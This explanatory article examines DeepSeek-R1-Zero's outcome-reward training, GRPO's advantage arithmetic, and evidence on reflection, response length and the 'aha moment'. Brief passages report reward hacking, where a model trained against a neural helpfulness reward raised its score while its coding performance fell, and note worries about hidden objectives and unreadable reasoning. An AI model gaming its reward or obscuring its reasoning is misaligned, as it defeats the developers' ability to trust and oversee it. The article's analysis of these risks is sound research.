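# DeepSeek-R1-Zero's Unprompted Reasoning Behaviours as Evidence About What Outcome Reward Shapes

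## What was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and how was it trained?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, alongside a more polished model called DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by further training a model that had only learned to predict text, using mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. The training rewarded correct final answers and a simple layout, and it gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model's responses also became much longer, and it revisited earlier steps more often and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

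Some readers took this as proof that rewarding correct answers is enough for a model to discover how to reason. The run also added to two worries in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One is that this kind of training could produce a model that searches internally for ways to meet an objective other than the one it was trained on. The other is that it could push a model's reasoning into a form that people can't read. How strongly the behaviours support the claim or either worry depends a good deal on exactly what DeepSeek did.

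### Demonstrations, outcome rewards and process rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. A base model has learned those probabilities only by predicting text, mostly web pages and books, and hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because some of the text it learned from, such as exam papers, lists questions one after another. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

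Developers can train a base model to solve problems in several ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations, or written solutions. For example, Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* includes the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20?" A demonstration would list the eight primes and add them up to get 77. Training on it makes the model more likely to write that text, token by token.

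In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If the correct answer to a sum is 77, a response that gives 77 scores 1 and any other scores 0, so a correct addition and one with two errors that cancel out get the same score. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so a person or another model has to judge each one. For chatbots, developers have long used a third kind of reward, which comes from a neural network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Lambert notes that chatbot and mathematics training use the same algorithms but differ in the source of the score.

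R1-Zero looked like a clean test because DeepSeek trained it without demonstrations or process rewards, two obvious sources of reasoning habits. A model trained on demonstrations probably checks its arithmetic because the demonstrations included such checks, and one trained with process rewards perhaps does so because the graders favoured checking. R1-Zero's reward did not explicitly favour checking, backtracking or length, so when these increased, the outcome reward seemed the likely cause.

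DeepSeek also left demonstrations out because it thought imitating them might hold a model back. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the work that Nature published that September, the company argued that human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification.

This test does not fully isolate the effect of the outcome reward, though, because the base model, the prompt and the training algorithm could also have contributed to the behaviours.

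### R1-Zero and R1

R1's features are easily misattributed to R1-Zero. Both start from the same base model, but DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on several thousand long worked examples, which were heavily edited R1-Zero responses. DeepSeek sampled multiple responses to each prompt and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that begin with an effort to understand the problem, followed by first-person reasoning that includes reflection and verification.

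DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, followed by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. A last round of reinforcement learning added neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

So R1's training examples included reflection. According to the Nature supplement, R1 tends to write "I" while it works, whereas R1-Zero more often writes "we" or avoids the first person. DeepSeek explained the difference mainly in commercial terms, saying that users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It conceded that the style may lead users to place unwarranted trust in the model, and stated that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence.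 Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that peer reviewers' comments led the company to cut back on anthropomorphic description more generally.

An R1 transcript full of "wait, let me check that" is therefore almost worthless as evidence about outcome reward. Only R1-Zero and runs trained like it can provide useful evidence.

### The run, step by step

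DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which DeepSeek says contained a lot of mathematics and code, and with them many examples of written-out reasoning.

DeepSeek-AI put every training question in the same template. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, and it requires separately tagged blocks for the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek-AI wrote that they deliberately limited the instructions to this layout. They did not ask for reflection or recommend any problem-solving strategy because they wanted to observe how the model developed without such hints.

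That restraint matters, but DeepSeek still used the template to ask for thinking before the answer, so the presence of a chain of thought in R1-Zero's responses was prompted. The template did not specify the content or length of the chain of thought, so a behaviour can be called unprompted only in those respects.

The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score accuracy. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference answer. For programming, DeepSeek checked the model's code with a compiler and a set of test cases. The format score depended on whether the model had put its thinking between the right tags. Neither score assessed the content of the reasoning, so a correct answer earned the full accuracy reward even if the derivation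 was broken, mixed several languages or included many dead ends.

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge either outcomes or steps, mainly because of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring and gets high scores without doing the task well. The company later reported a case from its own work in which a model was trained against a neural reward for helpfulness, and its reward score kept rising while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Retraining a judge to keep up with the model also takes computing power and complicates the rest of the training process.

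DeepSeek listed process rewards among its failed attempts and described further problems with them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automated labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek added that its failures don't rule out the approach. Still, they show that it left process rewards out of R1-Zero largely for engineering reasons, whereas it chose the bare template to observe the model's behaviour.

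At each training step, DeepSeek drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 responses to each, for a total of 512. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536 for the last fifth of the run. A bend in a training curve near that step may therefore reflect the higher limit.

The number of distinct questions is less certain. The Nature supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. That total doesn't match the reported length of R1-Zero's training run. The run had 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in all. DeepSeek described this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions, whereas 80,000 would have meant more than four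 passes. The list may describe a different run, or only part of the data.

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. This excludes the cost of training the base model.

### How a score becomes a change in the model

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on its rewards. GRPO compares the reward for each response with the rewards for the other responses the model wrote to the same question. The older algorithm it builds on, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead trains a second network to use a partial response to predict the reward the full response will earn. DeepSeek argued that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it wrote at the start.

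The comparison yields a number called the advantage. For response i in a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses follow the required format and 4 are correct. The format reward is the same for every response, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and we can score correct responses as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The mean is then 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 16 values sum to zero.

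When rewards are either right or wrong, the advantage has a simple formula, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) use as their starting point in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. The advantage of a correct response is the square root of (number wrong / number correct), and the advantage of a wrong response is minus the square root of (number correct / number wrong). Rare successes therefore get large weights.

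| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Overall strength of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

The last column follows from a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove for rewards of this kind in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They set aside the safeguards described below and show that the update from one question equals a direction multiplied by a strength. The direction is the average parameter change that would make the correct responses more likely, minus the average change that would make the wrong ones more likely. The strength is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is largest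 when the model gets a question right half the time, so such questions change the model the most, even though each success on them earns a modest advantage.

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training raises the probability of all the response's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO limits these changes by clipping the update once the new probabilities have moved too far from those that produced the responses, and by adding a penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version, so the penalty limited how far the model moved from a recent version of itself, not from the original base model.

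The outcome reward strengthens a habit, such as re-checking a step, to the extent that the habit appears in a larger share of the right answers to a question than of the wrong ones. This holds whether or not the habit caused the right answers. With the numbers above, suppose one of the four correct responses and three of the twelve wrong ones contain a re-check, which is a quarter of each group. The upward push is 1.73 and the downward push is 3 × 0.58 ≈ 1.73, so they cancel. If three of the four correct responses contain a re-check instead, and the wrong ones are unchanged, the net push is about +3.5 and re-checking becomes more common.

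Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Training rewards every token of a correct response, including tangents and dead ends, and Kambhampati thinks it is a delusion to train on outcomes alone and then believe that the model has "learned something about the process". That seems too strong in general, because over millions of responses a useless tangent should appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so training should not reinforce it. But his criticism holds for any single response and for tangents that happen to accompany correct answers.

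Lucky guesses are rewarded in the same way. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random will be right in 4 of 16 responses on average, as in the worked example, and each lucky pick gets the same +1.73 as a sound derivation would. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm in which the weight of a correct response doesn't depend on how rare it is. A model with half a billion parameters averaged 36.6% across eight mathematics benchmarks with this version, compared with 34.2% with ordinary GRPO. The gain is modest and the model is more than a thousand times smaller than R1-Zero, so this is weak evidence about how much guessing mattered in DeepSeek's run, but the same logic applies wherever answers are easy to guess.

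### Reward acts only on what the model already writes

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for the rest of the argument. When all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing. (Early in training there is an exception. If some responses keep to the format and others don't, the format reward still separates them, but the model learns only about tags.)

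This happens often with hard problems. Bay and Yearick give the chance that all G responses succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one try. With 16 responses, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces no update 44% of the time. This rises to 85% at a 1% success rate and 98% at 0.1%. If the success rate is zero, more samples don't help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region at or near zero the "dead zone". The zone was large on its set of hard problems, where ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 tries.

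Kambhampati concluded in Science News that DeepSeek needed to start with a model that was already decent at guessing. Training can move the right answer to the top only if it is already among the model's likely guesses.

The same limit applies to ways of reasoning. The reward can make re-checks more frequent only after the model has written some in responses that scored higher than others to the same question. This follows from the algorithm, whichever explanation of R1-Zero's behaviour is correct.

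Each of the 10,400 training steps reinforced responses from the model as it stood at that step, so R1-Zero's final behaviours were not necessarily all present in DeepSeek-V3-Base. A phrase that the base model writes once in ten thousand responses can become common, and the model may then combine it with other habits in ways the base model would practically never have produced. Whether to call the result discovery or amplification depends on how far this process went, which the formula doesn't show. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether reinforcement learning finds new capabilities or elicits what a model learned from text.

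### Four explanations

The behaviours could have appeared for at least four reasons. More than one could apply, and different behaviours may well have different causes.

- The reward led the model to discover the behaviours. This was DeepSeek's own reading in January 2025, when it wrote that with the right incentives the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". If that is right, the base model should show the behaviours rarely or never, and they should help it get answers right.
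- The reward amplified behaviours that the base model had. DeepSeek came close to this view too, in the Nature supplement, where it credits the base model's exposure to reasoning traces with giving reinforcement learning plausible solutions to choose from. Samples from the untrained base model should then already contain the behaviours, and the same training should turn out differently on base models that lack them.
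- The algorithm produced them as a side effect. GRPO makes choices that have nothing to do with whether an answer is right, such as how it averages over responses of different lengths, and these could favour certain kinds of text. In that case, changing the algorithm while keeping the reward fixed should change the behaviour.
- They drifted in because nothing opposed them. The rewards took no account of which language the model reasoned in, for instance, or of whether anyone could follow it. A habit that arrived this way needn't help with accuracy at all, and a small reward against it should remove it at little cost.

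## Which behaviours appeared during training, and how were they measured?

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's accuracy, the length of its responses and its use of ten words that suggest reflection. It also published one example of the model changing its approach partway through a problem, and mentioned language mixing without measuring it. The accuracy results are solid, but the measures of reflection are much weaker. This is a problem because the debate about outcome reward is largely about reflection.

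### Accuracy

AIME 2024 has 30 problems with whole-number answers. DeepSeek measured the share of single attempts that were correct, averaged over many samples. The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports a rise from the same starting point to 77.9%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%.

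Accuracy more than quadrupled by either figure, but neither version explains the higher one. Chance is an unlikely cause, because with 16 responses to each of 30 problems, the standard error is at most about two percentage points, and the gap is almost seven. Perhaps DeepSeek tested a later copy of the model the second time. On the January plot, accuracy was about 67% at step 8,000, so 71.0% is roughly what the model might have scored just before DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. But the two versions report identical scores for R1-Zero on MATH-500, two programming benchmarks, and AIME by majority vote (86.7%). A later copy should have scored differently on those too, unless DeepSeek reran only some of the tests.

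The model could have memorised some answers to the 2024 AIME, because the exam took place early that year and the base model's training text runs to July. DeepSeek removed text that shared any ten-word sequence with a test question, but conceded that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better test, since it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorised answers can't account for much of its ability.

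The Nature supplement breaks accuracy down by difficulty on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions graded from level 1 to level 5. Levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5 from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek describes the gain at level 5 as the most dramatic, but the model had the most room to improve there. Its error rate fell by a little over three quarters at both level 4 (from 22% to 5%) and level 5 (from 45% to 10%). Small differences between levels mean little, since level 1 has only 43 problems and one more failure there lowers accuracy by 2.3 points.

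The model's starting accuracy is more informative than its gains. Near the beginning of training, it already solved over half of the hardest problems in MATH, so there were many correct responses to such problems for the reward to reinforce from the first steps.

### Response length

DeepSeek plotted the average length of R1-Zero's responses to its training questions. The average rose steadily during training, which DeepSeek describes as growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, recorded an average of about 11,000 tokens per puzzle from the finished model. Those puzzles differ from the training questions, so this figure is only a rough guide to the average length at the end of training.

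DeepSeek calls response length "thinking time", but the plot can't show that the text is thought. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to treating the text before an answer, or the amount of it, as thought. Calling it that implies that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take. It's safer to read the plot as a record of how much text the model wrote. Whether the extra text helped, and why the model wrote more, are separate questions.

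The Nature version also describes the growth as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That may be fair for the first four fifths of the run, but it isn't for the last fifth, because DeepSeek reports a "significant jump" in response length and performance at step 8,200, when it raised the length limit.

### Counting reflective words

To measure reflection, DeepSeek asked three experts to suggest words that signal it and merged their suggestions into one list: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the supplement, the count of these words rose gradually to 5 to 7 times its starting level.

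Some of the words are poor signs of reflection. "But" and "however" are ordinary connectives. A mathematics problem may ask the solver to "evaluate" an integral, and a program may need to handle an "error". The list also omits phrases such as "let's try again". Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* uses a different, human-verified list for a similar purpose, with entries such as "recheck", "re-evaluate" and "try again". It leaves out "wait" because the word doesn't necessarily signify self-reflection. The paper also reports that different models use different words for self-reflection. One model could well use different words at different points in its training too, so the count for a word might rise simply because the model had switched to it from another.

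The bigger difficulty is that DeepSeek doesn't say what the count is measured over. It labels the vertical axis of its plot as the frequency of reflective words, and the axis runs to 14,000. That can't be a number per response, since a response of around 10,000 tokens can't contain 14,000 reflective words, and it can't be a number per thousand tokens either. It must be a total over some batch of responses, but DeepSeek doesn't give the size of the batch.

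If the batch always held the same number of responses, the number of reflective words per response also rose 5- to 7-fold. But the responses were getting longer too, so the rate per token may have fallen. For illustration, suppose the average response grew 15-fold, from 700 tokens to 10,500, which fits "hundreds to thousands" and ARC Prize's measurement. A typical thousand tokens would then contain between a third and a half as many reflective words as before. If length had grown only sixfold, the rate would have stayed about flat. The rate would have clearly risen only if length had grown less than fivefold, which looks unlikely.

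Even if the rate fell, the model could still be reflecting more on each problem, and the extra re-checks might be what makes its responses more accurate. But the 5- to 7-fold rise is weak evidence that training favoured reflection in particular, because a model that wrote more of everything would produce the same curve. DeepSeek itself concludes from the rise that reinforcement learning "plays a key role in generating long-chain intermediate tokens", which is a claim about length.

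DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of how often reflective words appeared in right and wrong answers. This would have been much better evidence, because GRPO acts on the difference between the two. DeepSeek had the text and score of every response, so it could easily have counted reflective words per thousand tokens for each group.

### "Wait" and the length limit

DeepSeek also separately plotted how often the model used the word "wait". The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this to suggest that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

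This time, longer responses can't fully explain the increase. The count for "wait" went from almost nothing to large spikes, on an axis that runs to 1,400, so it grew faster than the text around it. But the axis for all ten words runs ten times as high, so "wait" probably made up only a small part of the total even at its peak.

The table sets its timing beside AIME accuracy, with the middle values read roughly from DeepSeek's January plot.

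| Training step | AIME 2024 accuracy | Use of "wait" | Length limit in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.6% | nearly absent | 32,768 |
| 2,000 | about 45% | nearly absent | 32,768 |
| 4,000 | about 55% | occasional use begins | 32,768 |
| 8,000 | about 67% | spikes follow | 32,768, doubled at step 8,200 |
| 10,400 | 77.9% (Nature version) | spiking | 65,536 |

Accuracy eventually rose by 62 points. It had gained about 39 of them by step 4,000, when the model hardly ever wrote "wait", and about 51 by step 8,000. So the word people most associate with R1-Zero had little to do with most of its improvement. Other forms of checking may have contributed, since the count for the whole list rose throughout training.

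The spikes also begin close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length, so the two may be connected. Longer responses have more places for a "wait". The higher limit also changed which responses could earn a reward. A response that hits the limit is cut off before its final answer and earns no accuracy reward. Responses in which the model keeps revising its reasoning are probably more likely than most to hit the limit. With the higher limit, some of them could finish, and training would reinforce every "wait" in those that finished correctly. The timing could also be a coincidence.

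We can't distinguish these possibilities from one run. The supplement places the spikes "after step 8000", so they may have started before or after the limit changed. DeepSeek could have settled this by continuing training twice from a checkpoint at step 8,200, once with the old limit and once with the new one. Without that comparison, the spikes are weak evidence for a spontaneous new stage of learning.

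### The "aha moment"

The most famous evidence from the run is a single response by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. DeepSeek then omits some of the text, and the example resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step to find the correct sum. It returns to the original equation and repeats the same steps, but DeepSeek cuts the example off just before the second squaring.

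The roots need checking at this point because squaring an equation can add false solutions. The quartic factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and only one of its roots, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. When a = 3, for instance, that root is 1, and substituting it gives √(3 − √4) = 1. A solver who skipped the check would add all four roots and answer 0, since the quartic has no x³ term.

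Backtracking means leaving a line of work and returning to an earlier point. The example contains it, because the model goes back to the original equation and starts over. Self-verification means testing a result, for instance by putting a root back into the equation as above. The model writes that it will do something like this, but the published text contains no test. It also contains no new idea, because the model repeats the same first steps after the "aha". DeepSeek doesn't show the final answer or report whether it was correct. The missing text may include a test or a new idea, but readers can't tell from the example.

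Another weakness is that DeepSeek picked the example from millions of responses. It doesn't say how many its researchers looked through or how often they saw anything similar, so the example shows only that the behaviour occurred at least once.

Later work has tried to define aha moments more precisely. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that other researchers had found self-reflection in models before any reinforcement learning, and concludes that reflection alone can't define an aha moment. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a change of approach only if it also improves performance. In the other reasoning models it tested, such moments were extremely rare. Mid-response changes of approach of any kind were uncommon, and responses that contained them tended to be less accurate. This undercuts the assumption that a visible change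 of approach is a sign of success. It doesn't necessarily mean that changing approach does harm, since a model may be more likely to do so when its response is already going badly.

A broader objection, which The Decoder reports from Kambhampati's group, is that words such as "aha" and "hmm" are just statistically likely continuations that readers mistake for insight. They are likely continuations, but so is every word a language model writes, including the correct answers. A "wait" could still be useful if the model is more likely to catch a mistake after writing it. Testing this requires looking at what follows the word and whether it changes the answer, which DeepSeek's counts don't measure.

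### What changed in the Nature version

Kambhampati told Science News that people have overly anthropomorphized the model's outputs to imply that it is thinking. Scientific American reported cuts to the paper's anthropomorphic language, and some of them can be seen by comparing the January preprint with the Nature version. In the preprint, DeepSeek called the episode an aha moment "for the model" as well as for the researchers watching it, and a "captivating example" of what reinforcement learning can do. The Nature version omits both phrases. DeepSeek also changed the preprint's hope of unlocking "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" to "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs". The preprint described reflection as something that would "arise spontaneously", while the Nature paper's conclusion says it "seemed to emerge organically".

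The revision was only partial. The Nature version keeps the remark about "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning and the claim that the model "autonomously develops" strategies. The caption under the algebra example still says the model learns to rethink "using an anthropomorphic tone". Both versions also say that reflection and exploring alternatives substantially improve performance, though neither compares responses that contain these behaviours with responses that don't.

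The Nature version changes the definition of the "aha moment", which matters more than the change in tone. In the January version, it was an event within a response, in which the model stopped and reconsidered its approach. In the Nature version, it is a sudden increase during training in the model's use of "wait" when reflecting, though DeepSeek still illustrates it with the same algebra problem. The original claim depended on that hand-picked example, while readers can check the new one against a curve. However, the curve spikes around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the longer limit may have contributed to the increase.

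### Language mixing

Language mixing is the least measured of the behaviours. The January preprint lists it, along with poor readability, as a drawback of R1-Zero. The Nature version adds that the model was "occasionally combining English and Chinese in a single CoT response", and links this to the base model's training on both languages. Neither version gives a rate, such as the share of responses that contain both languages, or reports whether mixing became more common during training.

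DeepSeek published a curve of language consistency over training, but it comes from a much smaller, 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had first trained on worked examples, not from R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, the published evidence is that it mixed languages often enough for DeepSeek to consider this a problem worth fixing in R1.

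## Did the base model already show these behaviours?

DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes wrote "aha", reconsidered a step or proposed to check its work before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't create these behaviours from nothing. It is much less clear how often the base model reflected, and whether it did so at useful moments.

### Samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base

In February 2025, Sea AI Lab reported reflective phrases in several smaller base models, but it hadn't tested V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. In March, the same group gave V3-Base 500 questions from MATH in R1-Zero's template (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*).

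V3-Base is a good subject for such a test. When the researchers gave it questions with no template, it answered less often than any other model they tried. They took this as a sign that it is a "nearly pure base model". Some other base models already behave like assistants, perhaps because their pretraining text included question-and-answer data.

The researchers drew eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. They searched the responses for 15 phrases, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", leaving out "wait" and "try again" because they gave too many false alarms. This list still gave some false alarms. For example, one response used "check again" only to describe trying the next value of k. So the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,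 judge whether each response contained reflection, and combined the two methods. At each temperature, they counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did.

By this measure, V3-Base produced "a decent amount of self-reflections". Liu and colleagues chart the number of questions for which at least one of eight responses contains reflection, which can be much larger than the share of reflective responses would suggest. If 1% of responses contain reflection, about 8% of questions will be counted. If 5% do, about 34% will be. The test therefore shows that V3-Base reflected, but gives little information about how likely any one response was to do so.

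The paper includes three examples. In the first, about a sum of sines, the model writes "Aha!" and proposes an identity, which is a new idea rather than a correction. In the second, about Pascal's triangle, it writes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows, which simplifies to n(n + 1)/2. In the third, a word problem about two dog walkers, it reaches an equation with no valid solution and suggests checking for an error and verifying the problem's conditions.

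The Pascal's triangle example is arguably better evidence of useful reflection than DeepSeek's "aha moment", because the printed text includes a correct step after the reconsideration. But the researchers chose it from thousands of responses, so it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's example. None of the 15 phrases appear in the printed parts of the three examples, which suggests the phrase search missed some reflection.

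### Why "wait" could still be nearly absent

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero hardly ever used "wait" early in training. The word appears in Liu and colleagues' Pascal's triangle example, but a single example is consistent with rare use. They left "wait" out of their phrase list, so they didn't measure how often it appeared.

The two groups' counting methods also make rare events look very different. Suppose V3-Base uses some reflective phrase in one response out of 200. With eight responses per question, the phrase would appear in about 20 of the 500 MATH questions, which looks like an uncommon but real habit. In one of DeepSeek's training batches of 512 responses, it would appear two or three times, which is indistinguishable from zero on a plot whose axis runs to 1,400.

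The questions and sampling also differed. DeepSeek trained at a temperature of 1, while the MATH test covered a range of temperatures. The temperature difference probably doesn't explain the low count, though, because Sea AI Lab found more reflection at higher temperatures in its smaller models.

DeepSeek's own count of ten reflective words also started above zero, since it rose 5- to 7-fold. If it ended near 14,000, the top of the chart's axis, it must have begun at about 2,000 or more. Many of those words were probably "but" and "however". Still, DeepSeek's data showed only that the base model rarely used one particular reflective word, not that it lacked reflection.

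### Self-correction during pretraining

The ability to correct mistakes can develop well before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters from OLMo-2, an open family of language models. It used 40 published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during pretraining.

In the main experiment, the researchers planted errors in chains of thought. They took a correct solution from an existing dataset or a stronger model, then had a strong model introduce small mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip or a faulty inference, so that the solution led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. A second experiment instead used each checkpoint's own wrong solutions to questions that every checkpoint of that size had failed. Both experiments covered six datasets in mathematics,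 code, logic and general knowledge.

Pairing 40 checkpoints with six datasets gives 240 combinations. The checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. This is a low threshold, because a combination counts after one success and the largest dataset had 9,070 items. The paper at one point describes the second result as success in about 64% of "task attempts", but 64% is the share of combinations with at least one success.

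The trends are more convincing. Accuracy on the planted errors rose with pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute. One 7-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual 4 trillion, when it wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

Models were worse at fixing their own errors. Across the six datasets, the correlation between compute and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. The correlation between compute and how often the models pointed out an error was more consistent, ranging from 0.49 to 0.88. The models seem to have learned to notice their mistakes before they learned to correct them.

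The researchers also tested how much the added "Wait," mattered on a set of school mathematics problems. Even without it, later checkpoints recovered from more planted errors than earlier ones. When the model acknowledged an error after "Wait,", it did about as well as when the researchers added "Wait, I made a mistake". Otherwise, it did about as well as with no cue.

These results concern OLMo-2, so they show what pretraining can produce, not what V3-Base had learned. In the main experiments, the researchers also supplied the "Wait," themselves. A model that can reconsider when given that cue won't necessarily produce the cue on its own, which R1-Zero learned to do.

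### What DeepSeek-V3-Base had read

The 2025 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* adds detail about where the base model's habits might have come from. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. However, some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek also says V3-Base could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had seen reasoning traces in pretraining, but it only infers that exposure from the amount of mathematics and code in the data.

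Media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model would have taken in any AI-written text already on the web. Both statements can be true, because V3-Base's training text ends in July 2024 and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The OpenAI answers in the data therefore came from earlier chat models, and may well have included step-by-step solutions, but not o1's long chains of thought.

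R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, but the base model's pretraining data did include some. Like supervised fine-tuning, pretraining makes a model more likely to write the text it trains on, including worked solutions in which the writer notices a mistake and starts again. Developers choose fine-tuning examples for the behaviour they want, whereas self-corrections in pretraining data are scattered among trillions of tokens of other text. DeepSeek hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't count how many self-corrections V3-Base was trained on.

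### Rare reflection and well-timed reflection

Someone who credits the reward with discovering R1-Zero's strategies can accept all this and still reasonably reply that almost any phrase will turn up if you sample a language model often enough. Solving problems depends on reconsidering regularly, and on doing so when something has gone wrong. On this view, the base model had the words and perhaps the individual moves, and training taught it when to use them.

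*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a base model and a trained model reflect. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, reflected in 0.6% of its responses to 500 MATH problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs reflected in almost all of them. When the researchers gave the base model the trained model's reasoning up to the point where it wrote "wait", and let the base model continue, it reflected 18.6% of the time.

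The base model was therefore much more likely to reflect in a suitable context, but it still didn't reflect at about four in five of the points where the trained model did. Some of the increase may come from style, since the borrowed text was in R1's conversational voice. The trained model had learned from examples, not from an outcome reward, so its near-100% rate isn't evidence about what a reward does.

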